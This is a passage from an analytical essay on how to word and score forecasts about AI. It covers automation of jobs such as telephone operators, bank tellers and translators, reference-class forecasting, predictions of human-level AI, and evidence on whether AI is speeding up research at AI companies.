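Entry-level jobs would have to fall by almost 12% a year, or about 17% by now, to halve at a steady rate between May 2025 and the end of 2030. The 16% figure covers only exposed occupations and compares young workers with others, so it doesn't show that the forecast is on schedule. The small overall fall doesn't rule the forecast out either, because the Axios article describes companies replacing people "almost overnight" once AI is good enough.

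Two studies of recent graduates report different results. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the official household survey for June to August 2026. It found that recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that some graduates, especially in computer science, face a market as hard as in a major recession. Both can be right, because computer science graduates are a minority whose troubles may barely affect the average, and because a graduate who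 takes a job in a café counts as employed.

McCrory's analysis of unemployment by occupation also found that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, relative to other workers, although he acknowledges that hiring of young people in such jobs has weakened. He works for Anthropic, but his conclusion contradicts its chief executive's forecast.

There is less evidence on Suleyman's forecast, although more than half of his 18 months have passed. Angelo cites a 2025 Thomson Reuters report in which lawyers, accountants and auditors were trying AI on specific tasks such as document review, with small gains in productivity. In July 2026 McCrory wrote that there was no occupation in which people used Claude for every task. Neither source measures the share of work that AI does unchecked, which would have to pass 50% by August 2027 for the forecast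 to come true. The part of the forecast about what AI will be able to do is much more likely to come true.

### How to word a forecast that others can score

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in January 2025 that his company and others would "probably" have an AI that year that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer". Nobody can say for certain whether he was right, even now that the year is over. Elon Musk has predicted artificial general intelligence for 2026, and without an agreed definition, his forecast will be equally hard to judge when that year ends.

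A scorable forecast can fit into one sentence:

> I give a [number]% chance that [measure] for [group] in [place], as published by [source], will be [above or below] [number] on [date].

Someone with Amodei's concerns might forecast how far the number of Americans aged 22 to 27 in white-collar occupations will fall between the second quarter of 2025 and the last quarter of 2030, as measured by the official household survey. Giving probabilities for several sizes of fall is better than giving one for a single size. Suppose the forecaster gives a 60% chance to a fall of at least 10%, 30% to at least 25%, and 10% to at least 50%. If the number falls by 30%, the first two events happen and the third does not, and the mean Brier score is (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.1²) / 3 = 0.22. A single forecast about a 50% fall would have scored 0.01, without showing how badly the forecaster had underestimated the chances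 of the smaller falls.

The claim about cause needs its own sentence, such as "If the number falls by at least 25%, I give a 70% chance that it falls at least twice as fast in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the rest." The forecaster should name the list of exposed occupations in advance. Claims about capability and claims about deployment also need their own sentences.

The forecaster should also say:

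- what the number would be if the recent trend continued
- which source replaces the first one if the statistics office stops publishing the figures or reclassifies the occupations
- which events, such as a war or a ban on the technology, would make the forecast void
- who will decide the outcome if the wording turns out to be unclear

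## Choosing a reference class

Only 3 of the 15 forecasts of change scored above came true by their dates. Someone making a new prediction about AI can reply that those cases are old, badly chosen or about different machines. Road and railway planners have had similar arguments for decades, and some use a method that makes the choice of past cases explicit.

### From a school curriculum to a tram line

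*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members' written estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

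The expert already knew about the other teams when writing down the first estimate, but had thought only about the project at hand. Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the inside view. The outside view starts from how similar projects turned out.

Reference-class forecasting does this in three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of similar cases, finds the distribution of their results, and then places the new case in that distribution. Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 that forecasters should pull their own estimate toward the class average:

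Adjusted estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between estimates of this kind and the results, so it is 0 if the estimates are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. Suppose the curriculum team's best guess was 24 months, similar teams that finished took 102 months on average, and r was 0.2. The adjusted estimate is 102 + 0.2 × (24 − 102), or about 86 months. This is much closer than the team's guess to the eight years (96 months) the work took, but it leaves out the 40% chance of never finishing.

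Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, helped turn the method into a budget rule for the British government in 2004. Of 172 completed road projects, 80% had cost overruns of no more than 32%. A planner who wants an 80% chance of staying within budget therefore adds 32% to the estimate for a road, or 57% for a railway. The first project to use these figures was a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated £255 million and added 25% for surprises, for a total of about £320 million. Consultants applied the railway figure to the original £255 million and got £400 million.

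The method doesn't always help. In *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 studies by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, most comparisons with conventional methods favoured the method, including one based on 420 Turkish buildings. But a study of a large Danish project found no improvement, and a study of 57 hydroelectric projects financed by the World Bank found that it would have stopped some good projects as well as some bad ones, with no overall gain.

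### What makes a class legitimate

The cases in a class have to resemble the new case in ways that affect the outcome. Making the class narrower improves the resemblance but leaves fewer cases. In one study that Cantarelli and colleagues discuss, forecasts became more accurate as researchers matched projects on more characteristics, but less reliable as the number of matching projects fell.

As in scoring, the forecaster should choose the selection rule before looking at the results. They should start from a large pool of cases rather than the few that come to mind.

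Choosing a reference class is harder for new technology, as Flyvbjerg acknowledges. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, for example, so researchers have suggested comparing its likely cost with that of other projects that were equally novel and complex. This assumes that novelty and complexity affect cost more than what the plant does.

Two further requirements matter little for roads but a great deal for AI. The cases should be reasonably independent, and forecasts that rely on the same technology are not. The cases must also have been able to turn out differently. Some roads cost less than planned, but no prediction of human-level AI could have come true before human-level AI existed.

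The rest of this section compares three possible reference classes for a new forecast about AI: experts' forecasts about single professions, which the earlier sections covered; past automations that are now complete; and predictions of when human-level AI would arrive.

### Telephone operators

Early telephone users told an operator whom they wanted to call, and the operator connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, and the first automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. Yet *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019) reports that the number of American operators rose from about 178,000 in 1920 to about 342,000 in the middle of the century. The number began to fall nearly 60 years after the first automatic exchange opened, dropping to fewer than 250,000 in 1960 and 40,000 in 1984.

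Most of the delay came before telephone companies adopted the machine. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919. Dial service covered 32% of its system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last exchange switched over in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) investigates the reasons using the company's archives.

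Connecting calls was simple, but much of the business depended on the operators who did it. They also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't do with a dial that had only numbers, so AT&T added letters. It also had to rewire exchanges, print new directories and teach the public to dial.

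The savings were largest in big cities, because the work grew much faster than the number of customers. A network with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections. In small towns a few operators could manage, so AT&T had little reason to replace them until the equipment improved or the town grew.

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared American cities that switched to dial telephone service at different times before 1940. After a city's first switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Young women's overall employment did not fall, because other jobs grew, especially in offices and restaurants. But women who were already operators were less likely to be working ten years later than similar women elsewhere, and those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

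Forecasts about telephone operators were also wrong in both directions. Congressional hearings in 1940 raised the fear that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years", but it took 38 years. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker wrote that the decline of the occupation "may be nearing an end", since no machine in the foreseeable future could handle the variety of calls that still went to operators. The following year, the Bell System, AT&T's group of telephone companies, installed its first permanent electronic exchange.

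### Bank tellers

The first American cash machine went into service in 1969. The number of bank tellers then rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* from the University of Michigan's Ford School.

*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) gives the usual explanation. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13, and banks increased the number of urban branches by 43% to compete for customers. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time selling loans and other services.

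The extra branches do not fully explain the result. If each branch needs 13 tellers instead of 20, banks need 54% more branches to employ the same number. A 43% increase would have left about 7% fewer tellers in urban branches (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). Something else must have made up the difference, perhaps growth outside the cities.

Bank tellers have become a poor example for the claim that automation does not destroy jobs, though people often cite them as proof of it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 tellers in 2025, about 43% fewer than around 2010, and projects a further fall of 13% by 2035. It attributes the decline partly to customers depositing cheques by phone instead of visiting a branch. The number of branches held up for some time, and Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* reports slightly more of them in 2017 than in 2007.

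The smartphone, rather than the cash machine, may be what finally reduced the number of teller jobs. The cash machine did part of tellers' work inside the branch, while the smartphone removed much of the reason to have a branch. If that is right, the 41 years between the first cash machine and the fall in employment were the time it took for a different technology to arrive, rather than a delay in the cash machine's effect.

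### Years from working machine to falling employment

| Case | Start | Employment begins to fall | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators, from the first automatic exchange | 1892 | About 1950 | 58 |
| Telephone operators, from AT&T's first dial telephones | 1919 | About 1950 | 31 |
| Bank tellers, from the first American cash machine | 1969 | About 2010 | 41 |
| Bank tellers, from the rapid spread of cash machines | About 1995 | About 2010 | 15 |
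| Translators, from Google's neural system | 2016 | After 2023 | 7 |

The choice of starting date matters almost as much as the choice of case. For both operators and tellers, counting from when large companies began to adopt the machine in earnest shortens the measured period by more than 25 years.

Translators are a recent addition, and their decline is still small, but their case suggests why AI may spread faster than the telephone switch did. A translation agency can start using new software in an afternoon, without rewiring a city or waiting for customers to learn how to dial. Hospitals and law firms are more like AT&T, because their billing, insurance and legal duties are all based on a professional doing the work.

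A class that includes only completed automations also leaves out every case in which employment has not yet fallen. Software beat a panel of radiologists at detecting pneumonia in 2017, and nine years later there is no sign that the number of radiologists has declined. Leaving out such cases makes the typical delay look shorter than it is.

### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

People who dismiss forecasts of human-level AI often say that it has always been 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, of which 95 gave some indication of when AI would match human thinking. Armstrong reduced each of these to one date, using the midpoint for a range and the year with a 50% chance for a probability forecast.

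Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) said human-level AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). They concluded that experts added nothing to the prediction of dates, and other writers repeated this conclusion.

The finding rests on a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts, a research group, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore end up among the non-experts, while a journalist who relied on experts counted as an expert. Brad Darrach, who wrote the Life article with the disputed Minsky quotation, was in the expert group. Ray Kurzweil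 and Rodney Brooks were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

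The groups now look different, though this doesn't show which is more accurate. Every group except "everyone else" still favors dates 10 to 25 years away. The numbers are small, but if people tend to say "about 20 years" whatever year it is, we can learn little from their dates about when AI will arrive.

Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another popular theory, that people predict human-level AI will arrive just before they die, in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

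### Who made the predictions

About 70% of the 65 predictions that Muehlhauser examined came from three groups: 23 from one series of interviews, 18 from futurists who knew one another from mailing lists in the 1990s, and five from the earliest AI scientists. If each group counts as a single opinion, the collection contains about 22 opinions. Contractors for an AI research institute had assembled the original collection, and most of the interviews had appeared on a website the institute created, which helps explain why these people were easy to find.

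Muehlhauser's history of the field also contradicts the idea that experts have constantly promised human-level AI. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. The collection has only three predictions made between 1971 and 1992, and none of them had much to do with the boom of the early 1980s, which was mainly about narrow commercial programs.

A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence.

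| Answer in 1972 | Share | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | By 1992 |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

Few people would have said such a computer existed in 2022, so the largest group was right. Simon and Minsky had made their famous forecasts only a few years before the survey. A forecaster who uses famous quotations as the reference class will conclude that AI researchers are far too optimistic, while one who uses the survey will find that about four in ten were cautious enough. The survey didn't record respondents' confidence, so it can't show whether they were well calibrated.

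### One forecast, several answers

Suppose a well-known researcher says in December 2026 that AI will do most of accountants' work by the end of 2036, and that fewer accountants will have jobs by then. The table shows what each reference class implies about this forecast. Several classes are tiny, so the last column again applies Laplace's rule of succession, which keeps a short run of failures from producing a probability of zero.

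| Reference class | Cases | Successes | Share | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of change in single professions | 15 | 3 | 20% | 24% |
| The same, with disputed outcomes read generously | 15 | 9 | 60% | 59% |
| Operators and tellers: employment falls within ten years of a working machine | 2 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| The same, with translators added | 3 | 1 | 33% | 40% |
| Predictions of human-level AI that had failed by 2012 | 15 | 0 | 0% | 6% |

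Answers for the same forecast range from 6% to 59%, even with no disagreement about accountants or AI. Someone could also start from the share of American occupations that shrank by at least a quarter per decade for any reason, which is 15%.

The 6% deserves the least weight. A list of predictions that failed before human-level AI existed contains no successes by definition, and a similar list for powered flight drawn up in 1902 would have had none either. Such a list is good evidence that some people were overconfident, but it can't show how soon human-level AI will arrive. Accountants' work might also be automated without human-level AI.

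The forecasts about professions are closer to the case, since they come from experts who named a profession and a date. But none of the 15 predicted a change in employment, so they are mostly evidence about whether AI will do the work. Operators and tellers do show what happened to employment, but they are only two cases, and using them assumes that a working machine already exists. If AI can't do most of accountants' work until 2031, only five years are left for employment to fall.

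This suggests using different classes for different parts of the forecast. If forecasts about professions suggest a 24% chance that AI will do the work by the deadline, and past automations suggest a 25% chance that employment then falls soon enough, the chance of both is 6%. The generous figures, 59% and 40%, give 24%. These probabilities are imprecise, but multiplying them shows that the researcher made two claims.

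### Choosing the class that suits the argument

People can choose whichever reference class gives the answer they want. A sceptic can point to failed predictions of human-level AI. An enthusiast can point to the 2022 survey of AI researchers, because nine of its milestones were reached by 2023, earlier than forecast. Both can say they are only following the record, so they end up arguing about which record to follow. Forecasts for public works have the same problem, and financial incentives make it worse. Cantarelli and colleagues report that sponsors may submit a low first estimate because they know the reference-class method will increase it later.

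Even careful forecasters have to use judgment. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, quoted in Collins's *The outside view*, describe choosing the right class as "both art and science". A written rule stops forecasters from dropping awkward cases later, but they can still choose a rule that suits them. The best protection is to report the answer from every class that a reasonable opponent might choose.

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a different complaint, that people had come to use the phrase for many unrelated things. Besides using reference classes, it could mean extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or distrusting claims that sound strange. Some of these may be good habits, but studies showing that reference classes improve forecasts are not evidence for the other methods, and calling them all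 "the outside view" makes them seem better supported than they are.

Kokotajlo proposed that people stop saying "outside view" and name their method instead. Someone who says that accountants are safe from automation "on the outside view" might mean that similar forecasts have failed, that most economists disagree, or that the idea seems far-fetched. If they mean that similar forecasts have failed, a critic can check by asking for the list. Naming the method shows whether the speaker used a reference class at all, though not which class is best.

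### Combining classes

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy tried to avoid relying on a single reference class in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He defined artificial general intelligence as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He then asked how likely such programs would have seemed to someone who knew when research began and that it had not yet succeeded, but nothing about its progress.

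Davidson started by estimating the chance of success in 1956, the first year of research. He looked at several reference classes, including technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, technologies that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. He considered values from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 plausible, and favoured about 1 in 300.

Each year of failure then lowers the chance for the next, by a more general version of Laplace's rule. If the chance in the first year is 1/m and research has failed for n years, the chance of success within the next k years is:

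k / (m + n + k − 1)

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 (m = 300) then gives a 16/379, or 4.2%, chance of success in the 16 years to 2036. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives 8.9%, and 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%. Davidson also measured progress by research effort and computing power instead of calendar years, which raised the estimates because both were growing quickly. His central estimate for 2036 was about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

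Davidson's approach lets two people who disagree see whether they chose different classes, different first-year chances or different measures of effort. But the calculation deliberately leaves out how capable AI has become. With effort measured in calendar years and m at 300, the chance for the ten years from 2027 is 10/379, or 2.6%, and it would be the same if AI had made no progress since 2020.

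A problem's age can be a poor guide to when it will be solved, for the same reason. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate how hard it is to predict an insight, and took its age as a hint that it was probably not about to be solved. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026.

A forecaster can also average the classes in the accountants' table. With half the weight on forecasts about professions, 40% on past automations and 10% on predictions of human-level AI, the average is 22% using the stricter figures and 46% using the more generous ones. With equal weights, it is 18% and 35%. In this example, the weights matter less than how the forecaster reads the disputed outcomes and whether translators count as a completed case.

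## What the record implies for forecasts of transformative AI

Sceptics and enthusiasts both use the record of forecasts about professions to argue about when transformative AI will arrive. Some expect it later because experts were wrong about radiologists or because institutions change slowly. Others reply that AI companies can automate their own research without waiting for hospitals or insurers, that AI has often improved faster than forecast, or that the failures of narrow tools are weak evidence about general systems.

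### Discounting experts because of radiology

The simplest argument for later dates has three steps:

1. Hinton, a leading expert on deep learning, was almost certain that AI would soon outperform radiologists, and ten years later hospitals can't find enough of them.
2. Many people who expect transformative AI within a few years are also AI experts, and they are predicting something similar about similar technology.
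3. Their dates are therefore probably too early as well.

The second step is the weak one. Hinton knew a great deal about deep learning but, as Gans pointed out, much less about insurance, regulation and the rest of a radiologist's job. AI researchers who predict when AI will do AI research know that workplace well, but they may know as little as Hinton did about hospitals, courts and schools, which transformative AI also has to change. Heads of AI companies also have a financial reason to predict rapid progress.

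Hinton was most clearly wrong about whether radiologists would still be needed, and less wrong about what software could do. Among the 20 forecasts scored earlier, four of the seven capability claims were right, and all three claims that a profession would disappear were wrong. Most forecasts of advanced AI are capability claims, so the record supports modest skepticism about them. It supports more skepticism about any prediction that the economy will change soon afterwards.

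The technology has changed the most. Most of the programs that radiologists found disappointing looked for one finding in one type of image, while current models write software, prove theorems and diagnose patients by text message.

A poor record is also a reason to give experts' predictions less weight, but not a reason to believe the opposite. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2036, and a panel of experts then predicts it. If such panels predict it 80% of the time when it is coming and 40% of the time when it is not, the person's estimate should rise to 46%. If the person concludes from the radiology episode that panels predict it 80% of the time in both cases, the estimate should stay at 30%. It should fall below 30% only if experts are more likely to predict transformative AI when it is not coming.

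### Whether institutions set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the view that AI is like a separate species that acts on its own and may become superintelligent.

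In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will limit how fast society changes. AI affects the economy only when people use it, and using it well often means changing jobs, rules and whole organisations, which takes years. The record of the professions supports this. AT&T took 59 years to replace its manual telephone exchanges, and American insurers and payers still want a doctor to sign each radiology report.

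Delays like these can be shortened, though, and the same essay gives an example from medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think most people stop there, when they should go on to ask whether trials could be made faster, for instance by doing some of the testing in computer simulations. Someone who uses the delays in radiology to predict the next 20 years assumes that nobody will reform the rules that caused them.

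A second objection is that businesses are already adopting AI unusually fast. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so their combined growth speeds up even if each company's growth rate stays the same. In addition, revenue measures customers' spending, and a firm can spend a lot on AI before it produces more or employs fewer people.

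AI might also do some of the adapting itself, for example by connecting a hospital's old computer systems, but it can't pass a law or make patients trust it.

The argument about institutions matters for forecasts of transformative AI because transformative AI is defined by its effects. In the earlier cases, the shortest delay between a working machine and falling employment was seven years, for translators. If AI that could do most office work had a similar delay, it would have to exist by the end of 2029 for employment to start falling by the end of 2036. Someone who accepts this argument can expect extremely capable AI in the early 2030s and still doubt that AI will be transformative by 2036.

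### Research that needs no licence

AI research may be an exception to this pattern. A radiology program needs a regulator to clear it, an insurer to cover it, a payer to accept its readings and a hospital to install it. An AI company that wants its model to do AI research needs none of them, because it is the developer, the employer and the customer. A failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing power. If the model speeds up research, the next model arrives sooner and may speed it up further, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Capabilities could then rise a long way before slow institutions made any difference.

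This argument works only if companies are free to automate their research, AI is speeding that research up, and the speed-up keeps growing. Companies are largely free to do this today, although governments could change that and companies have safety policies of their own. There is now some evidence on whether AI is speeding up their research.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5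 to 2.8, measured on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

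Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redacted material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This makes it hard to assess METR's finding that there are no obvious obstacles to further acceleration.

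OpenAI has published more about individual tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report with the subtitle "The jagged frontier", estimates how often agents finish research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
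| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The success rate would rise even without better agents if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, and it would understate the agents' improvement if researchers started handing over more ambitious tasks.

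These success rates don't show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving. In an earlier report from September 2026, OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than its measures of code and experiments suggested, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of whether AI is speeding up its own development. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. It credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. On 29 November, The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive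 self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

Both accounts could be true. If discoveries get harder as a field matures, AI could do much of the work while progress merely continues at its old pace. Still, the October statement deserves more weight as evidence on acceleration, because it rests on a measured trend and a few weeks is little time for that trend to change.

The differences between companies may also be real. Anthropic's models may have improved faster than Google's, which would fit METR's lower estimate for all developers together. METR suggests the estimate could also be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

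The companies and their reviewers disagree about thresholds as well. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed a separate early-warning threshold, though it agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in this assessment.

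### From faster coding to faster progress

Cotra argues that doubling overall progress requires far more than doubling researchers' speed. AI improves because companies use more computing power for training and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If computing power still contributes one unit, better methods must contribute three to double the total to four, so researchers have to find them three times as fast.

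Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

Rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power doesn't grow any faster than before, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. With less demanding assumptions, Cotra estimates four times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

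Critics of this calculation mostly question how easily AI can substitute for the rest of a researcher's work. The discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa considers the opposite extreme, in which coding and other work are needed in fixed proportions. If coding took half of researchers' time and AI makes it instant, they can at most double their output, because choosing and interpreting experiments takes as long as before. If coding took 80% of their time, their output could increase at most fivefold. A tenfold increase would require AI to also speed up choosing and interpreting experiments.

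Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says the size of the productivity gain could change people's forecasts of advanced AI. Its author would expect advanced AI much sooner if the gain proved larger than expected, and guesses that some people at Anthropic would expect it later if the gain proved smaller.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation of METR's result in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount a year later, so Anthropic may have had the same one-off gain.

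Future scores could help decide between these explanations. Models would keep improving at the new, steady rate after a one-off gain, but the rate should keep rising if AI is increasingly doing the research. The existing data can't settle the question, because a single doubling looks much the same in both cases.

The argument also depends on AI handling the messy parts of research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, benchmark scores implied that the best models could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam's estimates from the companies' actual work are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

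This gap is very large, but the measure may explain some of it. An 80% standard is strict when researchers assign vague or impossible tasks, and an agent that needs one hint from a person counts as a failure even if it saved a day of work. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

Kapoor and colleagues see a similar gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. They had leading agents carry out AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. AI's proofs of famous conjectures are consistent with this gap, because mathematicians had already chosen the problems and a computer could check each step.

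AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, although the speed-up may be well below twofold and nobody has shown that it will keep growing. AI research has no licensing body, which removes one cause of delay. The need for computing power, for judgment about which experiments to run and for checking results could still slow research. Transforming the rest of the economy would also require other institutions to change.

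### Forecasts that were too late

Many forecasts of AI capabilities, including those about mathematics benchmarks and the Navier–Stokes problem, gave dates that were too late. One view is that forecasters habitually underestimate AI, so people should now move their dates earlier.

This argument assumes that the same forecasters would make the same error again on different kinds of task. The worst misses were on tasks with clear answers, while companies' forecasts about driverless cars were too early. Surveys also make forecasts that were too late look more common than they are, because many of the forecast dates have not passed yet.

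*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, is a useful counterexample because it made many measurable predictions. It described AI fully automating coding and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. The scenario allowed 21 months from publication to the start of 2027. The same progress would take 32 months at 65% of the predicted pace, ending in late 2027, or 28 months at 75%, ending in August 2027.

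Within months, forecasters were instead underestimating AI progress. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because agents had improved faster than expected. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

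Well-informed people erred in both directions within two years. This is a good reason to widen the range of dates in a forecast of transformative AI, but a weaker reason to shift its midpoint. Someone whose forecast rests mainly on benchmarks with clear answers has more reason to move the midpoint earlier.

### Whole professions and general ability

Another reply to the radiology argument is that replacing an entire profession may take nearly general intelligence. A radiologist reads many kinds of scan, notices when an image is unusable, phones surgeons and teaches students. A tool that only detects pneumonia could not replace a radiologist, however accurate it became, so its failure to do so is weak evidence about whether a system that can learn all of these tasks could.

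Suppose a job consists of 20 kinds of task, and AI has a 95% chance of being able to do each one. If each task needs its own tool and the tools succeed or fail independently, the chance that AI can do the whole job is only 36% (0.95²⁰). With one general system, success at one task makes success at the others more likely, so the chance for the whole job could be much closer to 95%. Professions might therefore go decades without being automated, then become automatable within a few years of one another.

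The record partly supports the view that automating a profession depends on general AI ability. Programs built for single diseases barely changed radiologists' jobs, while general language models quickly changed how programmers write code. But translators began losing ground to specialised translation software years before general models were good, so automating some professions depends much less on general ability.

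Generality would not remove every obstacle. A general system that reads scans would still need an insurer willing to cover its errors. It would also have to be reliable at every task. OpenAI's success rates of 79% on one kind of research task and 25% on another show that current agents are still very uneven.

If professions do require general ability, they are also poor warning signs, because the profession Gans treats as a canary may not be automated until shortly before transformative AI arrives.

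### A worked update

A forecaster can use Bayes' theorem, which Ledley and Lusted applied to diagnosis, to calculate how much the record of the professions should change a forecast. They might start with a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2036. This estimate has to be formed without the record, or the calculation will count the record twice.

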